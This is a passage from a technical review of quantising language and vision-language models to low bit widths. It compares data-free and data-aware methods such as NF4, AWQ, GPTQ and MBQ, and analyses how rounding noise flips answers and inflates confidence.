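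$$c_j = \arg\min_i \left| q_i - \frac{u_j}{s} \right|.$$

A symmetric, evenly spaced 4-bit grid has a gap of 0.143 between levels. In NF4, the gaps next to zero are 0.080 and 0.091, and the widest gap, between −1 and −0.696, is 0.304. NF4 therefore represents small weights more precisely than the even grid does, and most large weights less precisely.

The design depends on the weights being roughly normal. Dettmers and colleagues tested the weights of each hidden unit in the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model for normality, and 7.5% of the units failed at the 5% significance level, where 5% would be expected to fail by chance. Across language models of 125 million to 13 billion weights, NF4 had a mean perplexity of 27.41, compared with 34.34 for evenly spaced 4-bit integers.

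NF4 is still vulnerable to outliers. If the largest weight in a block is 0.30 and the rest lie between −0.06 and 0.06, division by 0.30 squeezes the rest into the range from −0.2 to 0.2, where they share five of the sixteen levels. Dettmers and colleagues therefore use small blocks of 64 weights. With a 32-bit scale for each block, this costs an extra 32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight. Their remedy, double quantisation, rounds the scales too: it stores them as 8-bit numbers in blocks of 256, each with its own 32-bit scale. The overhead falls to

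$$\frac{8}{64} + \frac{32}{64 \times 256} \approx 0.127 \text{ bits per weight}.$$

### LLM.int8(): keeping the outlier features in 16 bits

HQQ and NF4 deal with large weights, while LLM.int8() was designed to handle large activations, because it rounds activations as well as weights to 8 bits. This differs from the weight-only "int8" that Kurz and colleagues tested. A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called features. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found that a handful of these features take extreme values in large models. In a model with 6.7 billion weights, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values across all layers, all in only six features.

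The model depends heavily on these few features. When Dettmers and colleagues set them to zero, perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000%. Setting the same number of random features to zero raised it by about 0.1%.

LLM.int8() therefore splits each matrix multiplication in two. It collects every feature that contains a value above 6 in magnitude into a set $O$ and multiplies those features in 16 bits. It multiplies the rest, more than 99.9% of the values, in 8 bits:

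$$XW \approx \sum_{h \in O} X^h W^h + S \cdot \sum_{h \notin O} X^h_{\text{int8}}\, W^h_{\text{int8}}.$$

The factor $S$ converts the integers back to the original units. It combines a separate scale for each row of activations and each column of weights. In a model with 13 billion weights, using these scales alone gave a perplexity of 16.48. Adding the 16-bit part lowered it to 12.45, the same as the unquantised model.

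LLM.int8() is a partial exception among data-free methods. It needs no sample set, but it uses the activations from each input to identify outlier features.

### Speed and convenience

The main practical advantage of data-free methods is that they quantise a model quickly. Badri and Shaji quantised Llama-2-70B with HQQ in less than five minutes, over 50 times faster than with GPTQ. Software can quantise a model this way while loading it. Data-free methods also work for any kind of input. The GPTQ and AWQ software that Badri and Shaji used accepted only text samples, so they could not run either method on their image encoders.

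These advantages have made data-free methods the easy option in widely used software. Hugging Face's *Selecting a quantization method*, a guide for users of its Transformers library, suggests bitsandbytes for ease of use and HQQ for fast quantisation without a sample set. It recommends GPTQ or AWQ to users who want good 4-bit accuracy and can prepare the model in advance. In PyTorch's *Hugging Face Integration* (2026), the example code turns on HQQ with a single setting.

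NF4 and LLM.int8() are quick to prepare, but both slowed down the three models that Rehman and Shafique timed, LLM.int8() more than NF4. With NF4, the software must convert the weights back to 16 bits before each multiplication, and LLM.int8() has to round the activations and separate out the outliers.

### What the weights do not reveal

HQQ and NF4 aim to keep the stored weights close to the originals, but the user sees only the effect on the model's outputs. If a layer computes $y = \sum_j w_j x_j$ from activations $x_j$, rounding changes its output by

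$$\hat{y} - y = \sum_j (\hat{w}_j - w_j)\, x_j.$$

A weight error changes the output in proportion to the activation that the weight multiplies. In a 13-billion-weight model, Dettmers and colleagues (*LLM.int8()*) found that the most common outlier feature had a median value of −58, while ordinary features usually stayed between −3.5 and 3.5. A weight error of 0.01 therefore typically shifts the output by 0.58 when multiplied by the outlier, but by at most 0.035 when multiplied by an ordinary feature. HQQ and NF4 treat the two errors as equal. A grid that reduces the total weight error can therefore increase the output error if it leaves a larger error on the weight that multiplies the outlier.

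This is probably why Kurz and colleagues call HQQ "more susceptible to activation outliers". They left the activations at 16 bits, so outliers could do harm only by magnifying the effect of errors in the weights.

In a multimodal model, the same language-model weights process both the image and the question. Data-free quantisation rounds two weights of equal size in the same group the same way, even if one mainly affects how the model uses the image and the other how it reads the question. LLM.int8() does not make this distinction either. It applies the same threshold of 6 to every token, although a feature can matter for an answer without being large.

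The resulting loss in quality depends on the model and the bit width. On Llama-2-7B, HQQ came within 0.03 of AWQ's perplexity at 4 bits without using any sample inputs, so minimising weight error can be a good substitute for minimising output error. However, that comparison used only text, and perplexity averages over all the tokens of a passage, while the answer to a visual question often depends on one or two.

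## Data-aware quantisation: using sample images and questions to protect what matters

Data-aware methods choose the rounding that least disturbs a layer's outputs on a set of sample inputs. The software runs the samples through the 16-bit model, records the activations $X$ that reach a layer with weights $W$, and searches for quantised weights $Q(W)$ that make

$$\|Q(W)X - WX\|^2$$

as small as possible. Unlike HQQ, they therefore take account of how strongly each activation magnifies an error in the weights. The drawback is that the results depend on the samples, which in multimodal work are usually 64 or 128 photographs with captions.

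### Scaling channels and compensating for errors

Two methods for text-only language models established the approach. AWQ (activation-aware weight quantisation) finds channels with large activations. A channel is an input feature together with all the weights that multiply it. AWQ multiplies the weights of such a channel by a factor before rounding and divides the activations by the same factor. Without rounding, the two operations would cancel.

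The four weights from the background section show why this helps. At 4 bits, the weight 0.05 became 0.02. If its activation is 50, the output is off by 0.03 × 50 = 1.5. Multiplying the weight by 4 gives 0.20, which rounds to 0.18 on the same grid, and the activation becomes 12.5. The output error is now 0.02 × 12.5 = 0.25. A factor of 40 would go too far, because the scaled weight of 2.0 would stretch the range and nearly double the step for the other three weights. The software therefore searches for a set of factors $E$, one per channel, that balances the two effects:

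$$E^* = \arg\min_E \bigl\|Q(W * E)(E^{-1} * X) - WX\bigr\|^2.$$

It calculates all the factors by raising the size of the activations to a common power, and usually tries 20 powers between 0 and 1 rather than every combination of factors.

GPTQ does not change the scales. It rounds the weights in sequence, and after each step it adjusts the remaining weights to offset the rounding error. Suppose the weights 0.05 and 0.12 multiply two inputs that are nearly always equal, so only the sum of the weights, 0.17, matters. Plain rounding gives 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12, an error of 0.05. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.02, adds the missing 0.03 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.15 to 0.18. The sum is then 0.20, which reduces the error to 0.03.

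GPTQ has a mixed record on multimodal models. When Li and colleagues quantised Qwen2-VL-7B to 3 bits, GPTQ averaged 68.7% over six benchmarks, compared with 66.3% for round-to-nearest. *Beyond Reconstruction Loss in Post-Training Quantization* reports nearly the reverse for the same model over five benchmarks, with 66.3% for GPTQ and 68.6% for round-to-nearest. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPTQ won only on OCRBench and TextVQA, which both require reading text in images, and lost on the other four.

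### Modality-balanced quantisation

AWQ and GPTQ treat every token in the sample inputs alike. Li and colleagues designed modality-balanced quantisation (MBQ) after finding that errors on image tokens do much less harm than errors on text tokens. They ran a photograph and its caption through LLaVA-OneVision-7B, another multimodal model, and computed the gradient of the training loss with respect to each token's features in the 13th layer. The gradient measures how much the loss changes when the features change slightly. Its average size was more than ten times greater for text tokens than for image tokens.

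They suggest this is because neighbouring image patches repeat much of the same information, and because multimodal models tend to rely more on what the language model learned from text than on the picture. An image also contributes many tokens (729 with this model's encoder), so an unweighted search can focus mostly on errors that hardly matter.

To turn the gradients into weights, Li and colleagues start from a linear approximation. If rounding changes a layer's output $Y$ by $\Delta$, the loss changes by about

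$$L(Y + \Delta) - L(Y) \approx g^T \Delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient. They split $\Delta$ into its image part and its text part and replace the individual gradients in each part with their average absolute value, $\bar g_v$ for image tokens and $\bar g_t$ for text tokens. For weight-only quantisation, the search then minimises

$$\bar g_v \bigl\|W X_v - Q(W * E)(E^{-1} * X_v)\bigr\| + \bar g_t \bigl\|W X_t - Q(W * E)(E^{-1} * X_t)\bigr\|,$$

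with absolute instead of squared errors. MBQ computes the two averages separately for each layer and otherwise searches for channel factors as AWQ does.

Because it averages the gradients, the expression is not a true upper bound on the damage, although Li and colleagues present it as one. The true change in the loss can exceed the expression's value if the largest errors fall on the few tokens with the largest gradients. This matters for visual questions because the answer to "How many bikes are there?" may depend on a few patches, and averaging over all patches dilutes their gradients.

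### Where the gain comes from

An ablation on LLaVA-OneVision-7B at 3 bits isolates the effect of each component. MMMU contains exam questions with images, drawn from many subjects, and SEED-Bench is a multiple-choice test of visual perception.

| Method | MMMU | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 46.0 | 71.1 |
| Round-to-nearest | 34.7 | 10.4 |
| Channel scaling with text samples (AWQ) | 36.6 | 51.5 |
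| Channel scaling with image-caption samples | 38.7 | 61.8 |
| The same, with modality weights and squared errors | 40.8 | 64.8 |
| The same, with modality weights and absolute errors (MBQ) | 42.0 | 66.4 |

On MMMU, the change from text to image-caption samples adds 2.1 points and the weighting adds 3.3. On SEED-Bench, the samples add 10.3 points and the weighting adds 4.6. As a control, Li and colleagues divided the tokens into two random groups and weighted those instead. This scored 1.3 points below MBQ on OCRBench, about the same as using no weighting, so the benefit comes from separating images from text.

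The weighting matters more when the software also rounds activations. A model quantised with SmoothQuant, which scales channels for this purpose, scored 41.6% on SEED-Bench at W4A8 (4-bit weights, 8-bit activations) with text samples. Its score fell to 10.2% with image-caption samples, but adding modality weights raised it to 64.4%. More relevant samples can make a model much worse if the search gives all their tokens equal weight.

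### MBQ at 3 and 4 bits

Li and colleagues tested six models on six benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy for weight-only quantisation, with RTN standing for round-to-nearest:

| Model | 16 bits | RTN, 3 bits | AWQ, 3 bits | MBQ, 3 bits | RTN, 4 bits | AWQ, 4 bits | MBQ, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 67.5 | 47.1 | 60.6 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 67.7 | 67.7 |
| InternVL2-8B | 72.5 | 69.8 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 72.5 |
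| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73.8 | 66.3 | 71.1 | 71.6 | 73.2 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| InternVL2-26B | 74.6 | 73.3 | 73.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 74.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 74.3 | 72.1 | 55.1 | 73.6 | 74.1 | 63.8 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 78.1 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 77.6 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 78.2 |

At 4 bits, MBQ never beats round-to-nearest by more than 0.6 points, and most of the models are within half a point of the original model. At 3 bits, MBQ's gains over round-to-nearest range from 0.5 to 18.2 points and are largest for two of the small models. For Qwen2-VL-7B, about four fifths of the gain comes from OCRBench and TextVQA. On SEED-Bench, the two methods tie at 74.8%.

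Much of the 18-point gain for LLaVA-OneVision-7B comes from one benchmark, SEED-Bench. The model's round-to-nearest version scored 5.9% on it, worse than guessing, which suggests it had stopped giving answers in the required form. Without SEED-Bench the gain is 9 points. *Beyond Reconstruction Loss* repeated the comparison on a partly different set of benchmarks and found a gain of only 2.3 points, from 68.3% to 70.6%.

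A data-aware method can also do serious damage. LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 17 points lower with AWQ than with round-to-nearest at 3 bits, and 10 points lower at 4 bits. AWQ's samples were plain text, so they contained no information about the activations that images produce.

Li and colleagues also read the replies of this 72B model to 188 open-ended questions about images. At 3 bits, the AWQ version gave 86 bad replies, including 30 that were empty or nearly so. The MBQ version gave 38, of which 37 were fluent but wrong. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B at W4A8, bad replies fell from 149 with SmoothQuant to 45 with MBQ, but the fluent wrong ones rose from 25 to 37. The comparison has no count for the original models, so some of these errors may already occur at 16 bits. Users can see that something has gone wrong when a reply is empty or garbled, but not when it is fluent, so a reliable confidence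 score matters most for the errors that remain after careful quantisation.

### Sensitivity token by token

*Fine-Grained Post-Training Quantization for Large Vision Language Models with Quantization-Aware Integrated Gradients* (Xiang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) replaces MBQ's two weights with one for every token. Li and colleagues had tried using the plain gradient for this and lost 1.5 points on OCRBench, because the gradient of many image tokens is zero. Xiang and colleagues found the same problem on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. InternVL2-8B at W4A8 scored 57.4% with one gradient weight per modality and 55.8% with one per token.

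Removing tokens one at a time and measuring the effect gave the best score, 57.7%, but needs a separate run for each token. Their method, quantisation-aware integrated gradients (QIG), approximates this at lower cost. It starts from the difference between a block's output $f$ with the original weights $w$ and with the quantised weights $w^q$, and traces how that difference grows as the input moves from a reference point $x^q$ to its actual value $x$:

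$$\text{QIG}(x) = (x - x^q)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial\bigl(f(x_\alpha, w) - f(x_\alpha, w^q)\bigr)}{\partial x_\alpha}\,d\alpha, \qquad x_\alpha = x^q + \alpha(x - x^q).$$

In weight-only quantisation, the reference point is zero. Each token receives a score for its share of the difference. The software clips extreme scores, rescales the scores to sum to 1, and uses them to weight the tokens' squared errors in the search for channel factors. These token weights reflect the error that quantisation causes, whereas MBQ's gradients reflect only the original model.

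Weighting each token separately helps less than introducing separate weights for images and text. Even the computationally intensive token-by-token removal beat MBQ-style weighting by only 0.4 points on VizWiz. Xiang and colleagues report an average gain of 1.6 points with QIG for LLaVA-OneVision-7B at 3 bits. In *Beyond Reconstruction Loss*, however, QIG beat MBQ by only 0.1 points on this model and on InternVL2-8B, and lost by 0.1 on Qwen2-VL-7B. That comparison used 64 samples for each method, half as many as Xiang and colleagues use.

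MASQuant, also from 2026, learns a separate set of channel factors for each modality and adds a small correction to make up for the differences between them. MBQ and QIG use a single set for both images and text.

### Balanced fitting

All these methods assume that keeping a layer's output closer to the original gives a better answer. *Beyond Reconstruction Loss* disputes this and proposes balanced fitting, which deliberately fits some layers less closely. The method first rounds one component of one layer at a time (its weights, its image activations or its text activations) and measures the change in the model's loss on the sample captions. Rounding raises the loss in most places but lowers it in some. When searching for channel factors, the method then tries more candidate powers in layers where rounding raises the loss and fewer in the others.

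There is fairly good evidence that low output error is a poor guide to accuracy, though the differences are small. For InternVL2-8B at 3 bits, increasing the number of candidates from 18 to 23 in every layer cut the output error from 2.34 to 1.85, but average accuracy fell from 72.4% to 72.3%. Balanced fitting had an error of 2.34 and an accuracy of 72.6%.

At 3 bits, balanced fitting averaged 0.7 to 0.9 points more than MBQ on three models. But it beat a simpler control, plain channel scaling with 20 candidates per layer and no modality weights, by 0.7 points on InternVL2-8B and only 0.1 points on LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Plain scaling scored 71.9%, 71.4% and 70.5% on these models, and MBQ scored 71.9%, 70.6% and 69.8%. MBQ's modality weights therefore brought no advantage over plain scaling in this test, contrary to the ablation by Li and colleagues. The two papers used different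 numbers of samples and partly different benchmarks, and the runs were not repeated with new samples in either to show how much the scores vary by chance.

The paper also counts how many answers changed between right and wrong across 12,824 questions per model. For Qwen2-VL-7B at 3 bits:

| Method | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MBQ | 20.3% | 9.7% |
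| QIG | 19.8% | 9.5% |
| Balanced fitting | 20.7% | 8.7% |

These rates imply that with MBQ, about 1,500 answers (12% of the total) changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and accuracy fell by roughly 3.5 points overall. MBQ's advantage comes mainly from keeping more of the original model's right answers, but the quantised model still got more than one in twelve of them wrong.

Some of the paper's examples come from VizWiz, where many photographs are too blurred or badly framed for the question to be answered, so the correct reply is "unanswerable". In these examples, the models quantised with MBQ and QIG often name a specific but wrong object, while the model quantised with balanced fitting correctly replies "unanswerable". Selective prediction should catch such wrong answers. However, the examples are hand-picked, and the paper does not report how often each method gets such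 questions right.

### Following the quantised model's own answers

The methods so far use samples with fixed text. But when a quantised model generates an answer, a single changed token can change the rest of the answer. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* compared the next-token probabilities of the original and quantised Qwen2.5-VL-7B. After the two models first chose different tokens, their probabilities differed 2.8 times as much with QIG, and 3.9 times as much with MASQuant, as when both models continued the same text.

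The paper's remedy, on-policy quantisation, takes its samples from the quantised model's own output:

1. The quantised model answers the sample prompts.
2. At each token, the software compares the two models' scores and finds the places where rounding has changed the preferred token or shrunk its lead over the runner-up.
3. At each such place, it forces one token and then the other, lets the quantised model continue for four tokens, and measures how far the two continuations diverge.
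4. It adjusts the quantisation to repair the 256 places with the highest combined score, while keeping the model's behaviour on the original prompts stable.
5. It repeats the process once with fresh answers.

This should help most with long answers. Most VQAv2 answers are a single word, so they have little earlier text that could contain errors.

### Does data-awareness always help?

The same paper includes a test in which it does not. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy over five benchmarks, which is 76.6% at 16 bits.

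| Method | W4A16 | W8A8 | W4A8 | W4A6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 74.1 | 73.6 | 73.8 | 51.5 |
| MBQ | 73.7 | 73.8 | 73.7 | 71.1 |
| QIG | 73.8 | 73.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| MASQuant | 75.6 | 76.5 | 75.7 | 71.6 |
| On-policy | 76.6 | 76.3 | 75.9 | 73.4 |

Round-to-nearest beats MBQ and QIG with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. MBQ does not beat round-to-nearest with 8-bit activations (W4A8) either. Round-to-nearest collapses only with 6-bit activations, where MBQ scores almost 20 points higher.

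OCRBench distorts the first three columns. Those methods score about 75% on it even at W8A8, compared with 86.2% for the original model. Rounding to 8 bits should not lower the score by 11 points, because Qwen2-VL-7B lost nothing on OCRBench at W8A8 in tests by Li and colleagues. A difference in how the evaluation was run seems more likely. Without OCRBench, the W4A16 averages are 73.7% for round-to-nearest, 73.8% for both MBQ and QIG, 73.2% for MASQuant and 74.5% for on-policy quantisation, compared with 74.3% for the original. Excluding it removes MASQuant's lead and leaves MBQ about level with round-to-nearest.

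On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by contrast, MBQ scored 73.7% at W4A16 and round-to-nearest scored 71.6%, though the paper copied these baseline figures from the MASQuant paper instead of rerunning the methods. Together with the small differences that Li and colleagues found, these results suggest that data-aware quantisation is optional for 4-bit weights on many models. It is much more useful at 3 bits or with heavily rounded activations.

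### The choice of samples

Most of these papers draw their samples from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with captions that GPT-4V wrote. The samples therefore contain long descriptions, whereas visual question answering has short questions and shorter answers. In *Beyond Reconstruction Loss*, replacing COCO with Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs, made little difference. At W4A8, the averages for MBQ, QIG and balanced fitting on three models changed by at most 1.2 points in either direction.

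A specialised model can depend on its samples much more. In *Density-Aware Calibration for Resource-Efficient Medical Vision-Language Models*, Dam, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to answer questions about images from inside the digestive tract, then quantised it with four sample sets of 128 items each. Their selection method, CoreCalib, divides the training questions into 18 clinical types, such as polyp type or number of instruments. Within each type, it groups similar images and picks typical ones from the densest groups. It then takes questions from each type in turn until it has 128. These 128 questions covered only 23 images.

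They scored the answers to 15,955 test questions with METEOR, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer. The 16-bit model scored 0.704.

| Samples | MASQuant (W4A8) | GPTQ (W4A16) | QIG (W4A8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 0.567 | 0.655 | 0.551 |
| Random medical images | 0.617 | 0.663 | 0.557 |
| CoreCalib | 0.623 | 0.665 | 0.558 |

With MASQuant, medical samples recover a large part of what COCO samples lose. Random medical images with the same balance of question types as CoreCalib's set give almost 90% of that improvement, and carefully selecting typical images adds only 0.006. GPTQ and QIG are much less sensitive to the samples. All the figures come from single runs, so the smallest differences may be chance.

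METEOR can also give a high score to a seriously wrong answer, because "there is a polyp" and "there is no polyp" share most of their words. In two of the published examples, the model quantised with COCO or random medical samples answers that there is no polyp when one is plainly visible, while the CoreCalib version reports it.

### Which parts of the model are most sensitive

In these experiments, quantisation harmed the language model more than the vision encoder. Li and colleagues rounded the language model of LLaVA-OneVision-7B to 3 bits and left the encoder at 16, which lowered the MMMU score from 46.0% to 42.0%. Also rounding the encoder, to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, did no further harm, as MMMU rose to 42.6% and VizWiz rose from 60.7% to 62.8%. This supports the common practice of quantising the language model first, but it does not show that encoders still work well at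 3 bits, where Badri and Shaji's smallest image encoder lost 18 points.

The language model seems to have no fixed set of sensitive layers. *Beyond Reconstruction Loss* found that the most sensitive layers and components differ between models and between bit widths. In a given model, though, the 10% of components with the strongest effects accounted for 57% of the total effect, and the direction of those effects was the same in every sample set tested. Weaker effects are less dependable because they can change direction once everything else is quantised too.

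Giving the sensitive layers more bits and the robust ones fewer lowered accuracy on Qwen2-VL-7B. In the paper's test, each layer had 2, 3 or 4 bits, with an average of exactly 3. Accuracy was 62.0%, compared with 70.5% when every layer had 3 bits. The extra precision in the sensitive layers did not make up for the harm from using fewer bits in the others.

### Accuracy without confidence

All five papers evaluate their methods by the answers, using accuracy or, in the medical case, overlap with a reference text. None reports calibration error, coverage at a given risk or any other measure of confidence in its main results. Their objectives give only indirect reasons to expect a good confidence signal. MBQ's gradients come from a loss that depends on token probabilities, so its search avoids errors that would change those probabilities. But these are the probabilities of words in a caption,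 and the target is always the original model, so a perfect result would reproduce the original's confidence, including its overconfidence.

On-policy quantisation comes closest to measuring confidence, because it tracks the margin between the original model's preferred token and its strongest competitor, defined as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B at W4A8, the average loss of margin was 1.61 before the on-policy adjustment and 1.07 after. If the two tokens originally had probabilities of 95% and 5%, a loss of 1.61 would change them to about 79% and 21%, and a loss of 1.07 to about 87% and 13%. The average treats any margin that grows as a loss of zero, so it cannot show whether rounding has made the model more certain of a wrong answer.

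## How rounding errors in the weights become confident wrong answers

Rounding errors affect both accuracy and confidence by changing the margin between a model's two leading answers. If rounding reverses the margin, the answer changes. If it widens the margin, the model becomes more confident in the same answer without any new evidence from the image or question.

### From a weight to a margin

The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

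$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit. If only two one-word answers have any real chance, the choice between them and the confidence both depend on the margin $m$:

$$m = z_1 - z_2, \qquad p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}.$$

A margin of 0 gives a confidence of 0.50, a margin of 2 gives 0.88 and a margin of 4 gives 0.98.

Rounding a weight changes a layer's output by the weight error times the activation it multiplies. Later layers transform this error and add their own, so the error in each logit is the sum of many small contributions. The margin between two answers' logits changes only by the difference between their errors, so an error that raises both equally has no effect on it.

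Suppose the question is "How many bikes are there?" and the 16-bit model gives "2" a logit of 6.0 and "3" a logit of 5.5. It answers "2" with a confidence of 0.62. If rounding lowers the first logit by 0.4 and raises the second by 0.3, the answer becomes "3", with a confidence of 0.55. If the same errors have the opposite signs, the answer stays "2" and its confidence rises to 0.77.

### How often the answer changes

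Because the error in the margin adds up many small contributions, a normal distribution is a natural first guess for it. Let the error $\varepsilon$ have mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, so that the new margin is $m + \varepsilon$. The answer changes when $\varepsilon$ is below $-m$, which has the probability

$$P(\text{change}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $x$.

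| Original margin | Original confidence | Chance of a change, $s = 0.5$ | $s = 1$ | $s = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.98 | almost 0 | 0.003% | 2.3% |

With $s = 1$, an answer with a margin of 0.5 changes almost one time in three, and an answer with a margin of 4 changes about once in 32,000. Doubling the noise raises the probability of a change by about a third at a margin of 0.5, but multiplies it by about 700 at a margin of 4. Coarse rounding can therefore change confident answers that finer rounding leaves alone.

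The share of answers that change depends on how many have margins near zero. If $\rho$ is the share of answers per unit of margin just above zero, adding up the formula over all margins gives $\rho s/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\rho s$. With $\rho = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, about 4% of the answers change. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) reaches the same result without assuming a normal distribution, with the share of changes equal to $\rho$ times half the average size of the shift, because only shifts towards the boundary can change an answer. In text-only tests on 19 models, this small-noise approximation held from 8 bits down to 5 and for most 4-bit models. It failed completely at 2 bits, where 94 to 100% of all token choices changed. A two-answer model also misses some changes, in which a third token overtakes the original top two.

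In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) tested the formula on eight reward models, which are networks that score the quality of a text. They compared the scores of a better and a worse answer before and after 4-bit quantisation. Between 89% and 100% of the decisions that changed had an original margin smaller than $2s$. The formula predicted too many changes in all 30 combinations of model and method, typically by 20 to 45%.

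The formula was less reliable for language models that judge two answers by generating "A" or "B". In two of six cases it predicted too few changes, most clearly for Qwen2.5-3B, where it predicted 23.6% and the true figure was 37.6%. Some of this model's decisions changed at margins of three to five times $s$, where a normal distribution would predict almost no changes. A visual question answering model also chooses between next-token logits, so it is more like these judges than like a reward model. The formula may therefore understate the risk to its confident answers.

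The normal curve fitted better in *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026), which examines two language models that fill in many positions in a text at once. With 4-bit weights and activations and $s$ fitted to the data, the predicted and observed rates differed by an average of 0.1 points for one model and 0.8 for the other.

A method can keep layer outputs closer to the original without preserving the margins. On a reward model with one billion weights, Shewale and colleagues found that the data-aware method GPTQ produced about a third as much error in layer outputs as round-to-nearest, but changed more of the decisions (9.2% compared with 7.0%).

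Accuracy can hide most of these changes. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) explains that wrong answers change more often than right ones because their margins are smaller on average. There are usually fewer wrong answers, so roughly as many answers go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. In one case from Shewale and colleagues, NF4 turned 60 right decisions wrong and 59 wrong ones right, out of 2,985.

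### Why noise can raise confidence

Suppose that the true margin is 0. The two answers are equally likely to be right, and the 16-bit model gives each a probability of 0.5. Rounding then puts one of them ahead by chance. The model outputs that answer, and its confidence is the probability of whichever answer the noise favoured. With $s = 1$, the average confidence is

$$E\left[\frac{1}{1 + e^{-|\varepsilon|}}\right] \approx 0.68,$$

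although the answer is still right only half the time. The absolute value is the source of the bias: the losing answer's probability, 0.32 on average, never counts as the confidence. The average rises with the noise, from 0.55 at $s = 0.25$ to 0.78 at $s = 2$.

These figures illustrate the selection effect and are not measurements of any model. Exact ties do occur, however, because logits in 16-bit arithmetic can take only certain values. Felicio found that the top two tokens tied exactly in 0.15 to 6.2% of choices, depending on the model and the text.

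The selection effect is strongest when the two leading answers are tied and weakens as the margin between them grows. The next table rests on three assumptions: the 16-bit model is perfectly calibrated, one of its two leading answers is always right, and the noise ($s = 1$) does not depend on which answer is right.

| Original margin | Accuracy and confidence at 16 bits | Accuracy after rounding | Mean confidence after rounding | Overconfidence |
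|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |

At large margins, the same noise makes the model slightly underconfident, because the softmax curve flattens near 1. Raising a margin from 4 to 5 adds 0.01 to the confidence, whereas lowering it to 3 subtracts 0.03. Even in this simple analysis, the overall effect of rounding on a calibrated model depends on how many questions have small margins.

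For selective prediction, the worst outcome is a right answer that becomes a wrong one with high confidence. The noise must then carry the margin past zero and well beyond it. The probability that an answer changes and the new one has a confidence of at least $\gamma$ is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{m + \ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}}{s}\right).$$

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, the correct one leads by a logit margin of $m = 1$, and rounding adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to that margin. The probability that the model switches to the wrong answer with a confidence of at least $\gamma = 0.9$ is 0.07% when $s = 1$ and 5.5% when $s = 2$, so doubling the noise makes such switches about 80 times as common. When the noise is low, the new answer usually wins by a narrow margin, and a strict confidence threshold would reject it.

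### Shrinking margins and the accounting rule

Rounding can also shrink margins systematically, which lowers confidence without necessarily changing any answers. Shewale and colleagues fitted the line $\tilde m = cm + b$, where $m$ is the margin before quantisation and $\tilde m$ the margin after. The slope $c$ was 0.62 for the smallest reward model with round-to-nearest and 1.00 for the largest with NF4. Reward scores differ from answer logits, but a slope of 0.62 in a question-answering model would turn a margin of 2 into 1.24 and a confidence of 0.88 into 0.78. *Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) similarly reports that, given identical text, a 4-bit language model had a smaller average gap between the probabilities of its top two tokens than the 16-bit version.

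Felicio's results seem to contradict this. Where the top two tokens were close, compression narrowed the gap about as often as it widened it (the median share of narrowed gaps was 50.4%). But proportional shrinkage has little effect on small gaps. A slope of 0.62 takes 1.5 off a gap of 4 and only 0.1 off a gap of 0.25. Rounding can therefore act like random noise on uncertain answers while it makes confident answers less confident.

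Whichever effect is stronger, overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, so

$$\Delta\,\text{overconfidence} = \Delta\,\text{confidence} - \Delta\,\text{accuracy}.$$

A quantised model can become less confident and still more overconfident, because overconfidence grows whenever accuracy falls more than confidence does. For example, if accuracy falls by 6 points and confidence by 1, overconfidence rises by 5 points.

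### Two small text models from 16 bits to 3

In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) measured mean confidence, accuracy and ranking (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance) at several bit widths. They quantised the text-only models Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B by round-to-nearest, with 64 weights per group, and asked each model 1,200 four-option multiple-choice questions, with the options in eight different orders. Confidence was the probability of the chosen letter after rescaling the probabilities of A, B, C and D to sum to 1.

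| Model | Bits | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16 | 0.676 | 0.494 | 0.182 | 0.687 |
| | 8 | 0.670 | 0.487 | 0.183 | 0.683 |
| | 6 | 0.679 | 0.512 | 0.167 | 0.686 |
| | 4 | 0.683 | 0.351 | 0.332 | 0.560 |
| | 3 | 0.767 | 0.254 | 0.513 | 0.499 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16 | 0.914 | 0.674 | 0.240 | 0.777 |
| | 8 | 0.910 | 0.670 | 0.240 | 0.778 |
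| | 6 | 0.926 | 0.683 | 0.243 | 0.782 |
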